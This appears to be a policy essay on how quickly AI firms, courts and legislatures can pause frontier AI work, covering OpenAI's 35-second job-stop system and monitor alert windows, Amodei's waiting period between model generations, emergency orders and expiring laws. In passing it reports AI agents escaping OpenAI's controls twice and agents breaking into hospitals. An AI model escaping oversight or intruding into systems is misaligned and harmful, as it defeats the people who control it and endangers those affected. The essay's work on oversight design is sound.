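On 28 September 2026, OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because it did not meet the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said the next day, AP reported.

OpenAI can stop work in progress even faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has an identity number, and the computers running the model keep checking whether that job still has permission to continue. If the central system fails, every job loses permission.

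The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic monitor triggers the stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they must pause the work. The response could therefore take about an hour, and much longer if the monitors miss the problem.

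Governments are slower, but how much slower depends on whether they already have the power they need.

| Decision | Time taken | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a research job at OpenAI, after an order | Up to 35 seconds | OpenAI |
| Ground the Boeing 737 MAX, after the second crash | 3 days | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Turn the draft of the Frontier Act into a bill | 7 weeks | Members of the House |
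| Pass the 1962 drug law, after the first Senate hearings | Almost 3 years | Congress |
| Enforce the EU's AI Act against model developers, after the first proposal | More than 5 years | EU institutions |

The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven weeks as fast for Congress, but the Frontier Act then sat in committee for months. American officials could ground an aircraft in three days because Congress had given them that authority decades earlier. Legislatures cannot respond to AI incidents as quickly as an AI firm can, but they can decide in advance who may respond and under what conditions.

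Even legislators have turned to AI firms for quick action. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws asked frontier developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe, "given the urgency". Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei similarly argued that month that laws take time and AI is moving quickly, so companies should set standards together while legislation is under way (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

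### Whom the fast decisions answer to

OpenAI's decisions are fast because few people make them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its safety policy from April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Nobody outside the company can vote on these decisions or appeal them.

The policy promises to "halt further development" if a model becomes critically dangerous before OpenAI has worked out the necessary safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary, although EU law requires the company to have such a policy. OpenAI also judges whether a model has reached that level. When it held back Astra 6.1, outsiders could not check how far the model fell short of the standard. The announcement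 came a day before OpenAI's president went to the White House to promise self-policing, so it was useful publicity as well as a precaution.

Speed did not guarantee a good decision either. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August to improve its security after the Hugging Face attack. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company's agents escaped again in September, and that it paused a second time because the improvements had proved insufficient. An outside inspector might have found the remaining weakness in August or missed it too.

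It would be foolish to make OpenAI ask permission before stopping a job. A pilot can abandon a take-off without consulting anybody, because stopping is usually the safe choice and a mistaken stop does little harm. OpenAI had two weeks during its first pause to show an independent engineer what it had fixed, but no American law required it to do so. A rule could let firms stop at once but require outside approval to resume after a serious escape, which would slow down only the restart, where delay is acceptable. However, a firm that needed permission to restart might hesitate to stop. The regulator could reduce this temptation by punishing a concealed escape much more heavily than a reported one.

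### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei's November essay proposes a delay at a different point. After training a much more capable model, a firm would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that the firm could still use the model for safety work.

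The aim is to keep people involved as AI takes over more of its own development. If each new model designs its successor within weeks, humans may not have time to notice a fault before the next model inherits it. A required wait between generations gives them more time. It also costs the firm less than holding back a release, because the rule would not by itself stop the firm from selling the model.

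Like American drug law before 1962, the proposal lets a firm go ahead when the review period ends unless officials intervene. This default protects firms from indefinite delay, but it also means that a model is approved if an understaffed agency fails to act in time. Kelsey stopped thalidomide under such a rule because she was stubborn and the company had left gaps in its application. An AI regulator would need staff who could recognise when a firm's evidence was incomplete, and the power to restart the review period in those cases.

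*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the rule's effect using a forecasting group's model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures depend on a highly speculative model, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A 126-day delay is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

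Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude models might separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Even if each wait added its full 14 days, the six would total 12 weeks.

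Anthropic describes its wait as an experiment rather than a permanent commitment, so it can end the wait at any time. A legally required wait would also bind its rivals, whereas a firm that waits alone may fall behind. The requirement would still be hard to enforce. Engineers at these firms use AI for much of their daily work. Better methods of making a model follow instructions also tend to make it more useful, so a firm could label a good deal of ordinary research as safety work. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei also wants might catch the worst abuses, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that firms are already giving them less access than employees have.

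The wait would therefore do little to slow AI development. It would be more useful as a fixed period in which outsiders could test each model before it began to influence the next one, with an agency able to refuse permission at the end. Amodei's other proposals would give regulators that power. Without it, the wait would only delay a dangerous step by a few months.

### Emergency powers

A 60-day deadline is too slow to stop AI agents that are already breaking into hospitals. An official needs authority to act within hours, as the Frontier Act's emergency orders would allow.

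Without such a law, governments improvise with existing powers. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objects to controlling frontier models through legally doubtful powers that Congress never designed for that purpose and that give the company no fair procedure. It wants legislation to replace them. Officials can use these powers quickly, but firms cannot predict when they will do so, and officials can use them for reasons unrelated to safety. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how easily officials can use a security power against a firm for asking for limits.

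In an emergency, a federal judge in the United States can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order normally expires within 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for a similar period. Anything longer requires a hearing. An emergency order against an AI firm could work similarly. Officials would stop the model immediately and present their evidence to a judge within days, in private if it was sensitive. If the evidence was poor, the judge would lift the order. OpenAI's two-week pause in August suggests that a large firm could survive a mistaken order of that length.

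Who renews an emergency order matters as much as how long it lasts. Under a 1976 law, American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. An official who declares an emergency will seldom decide that it is over, so renewal should require someone else's agreement.

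### Laws that expire

Legislators can also pass a law early, while they know little, and have it expire on a set date unless they renew it. This partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, because the law takes effect while AI is still easy to change and Congress has to reconsider it later, when more is known.

The 1992 drug law expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time. The 2007 renewal came after Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, had been on sale for five years. Congress used that renewal to let the FDA order new safety studies and warnings for drugs already on the market. Without an expiry date, the change would have had to compete with everything else for Congress's attention. The drawback is that drug companies negotiate with the agency over its fees and deadlines before each renewal, which gives them a regular chance to press for speed.

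Expiry dates can also end popular laws. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Its opponents only had to block a renewal rather than pass a repeal, so the veto points that usually protect existing laws worked against this one.

The drug law is safer because its lapse would hurt the companies too. The FDA would lose reviewers and approvals would slow down, so nobody with influence wants the law to lapse. An AI safety law that simply expired after three years would be like the weapons ban, with the best-organised lobbyists in favour of letting it lapse.

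Congress could instead make the duties to test models and report incidents permanent, and let the details most likely to become outdated expire. The computing threshold that defines a frontier model in state law is an obvious candidate for expiry, since many of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below it. If a lower threshold, covering more models, then took effect automatically, AI firms would have a strong reason to help write a better definition. They would have a strong reason to stay out of the process if the threshold expired without a replacement, because the duties would no longer apply.
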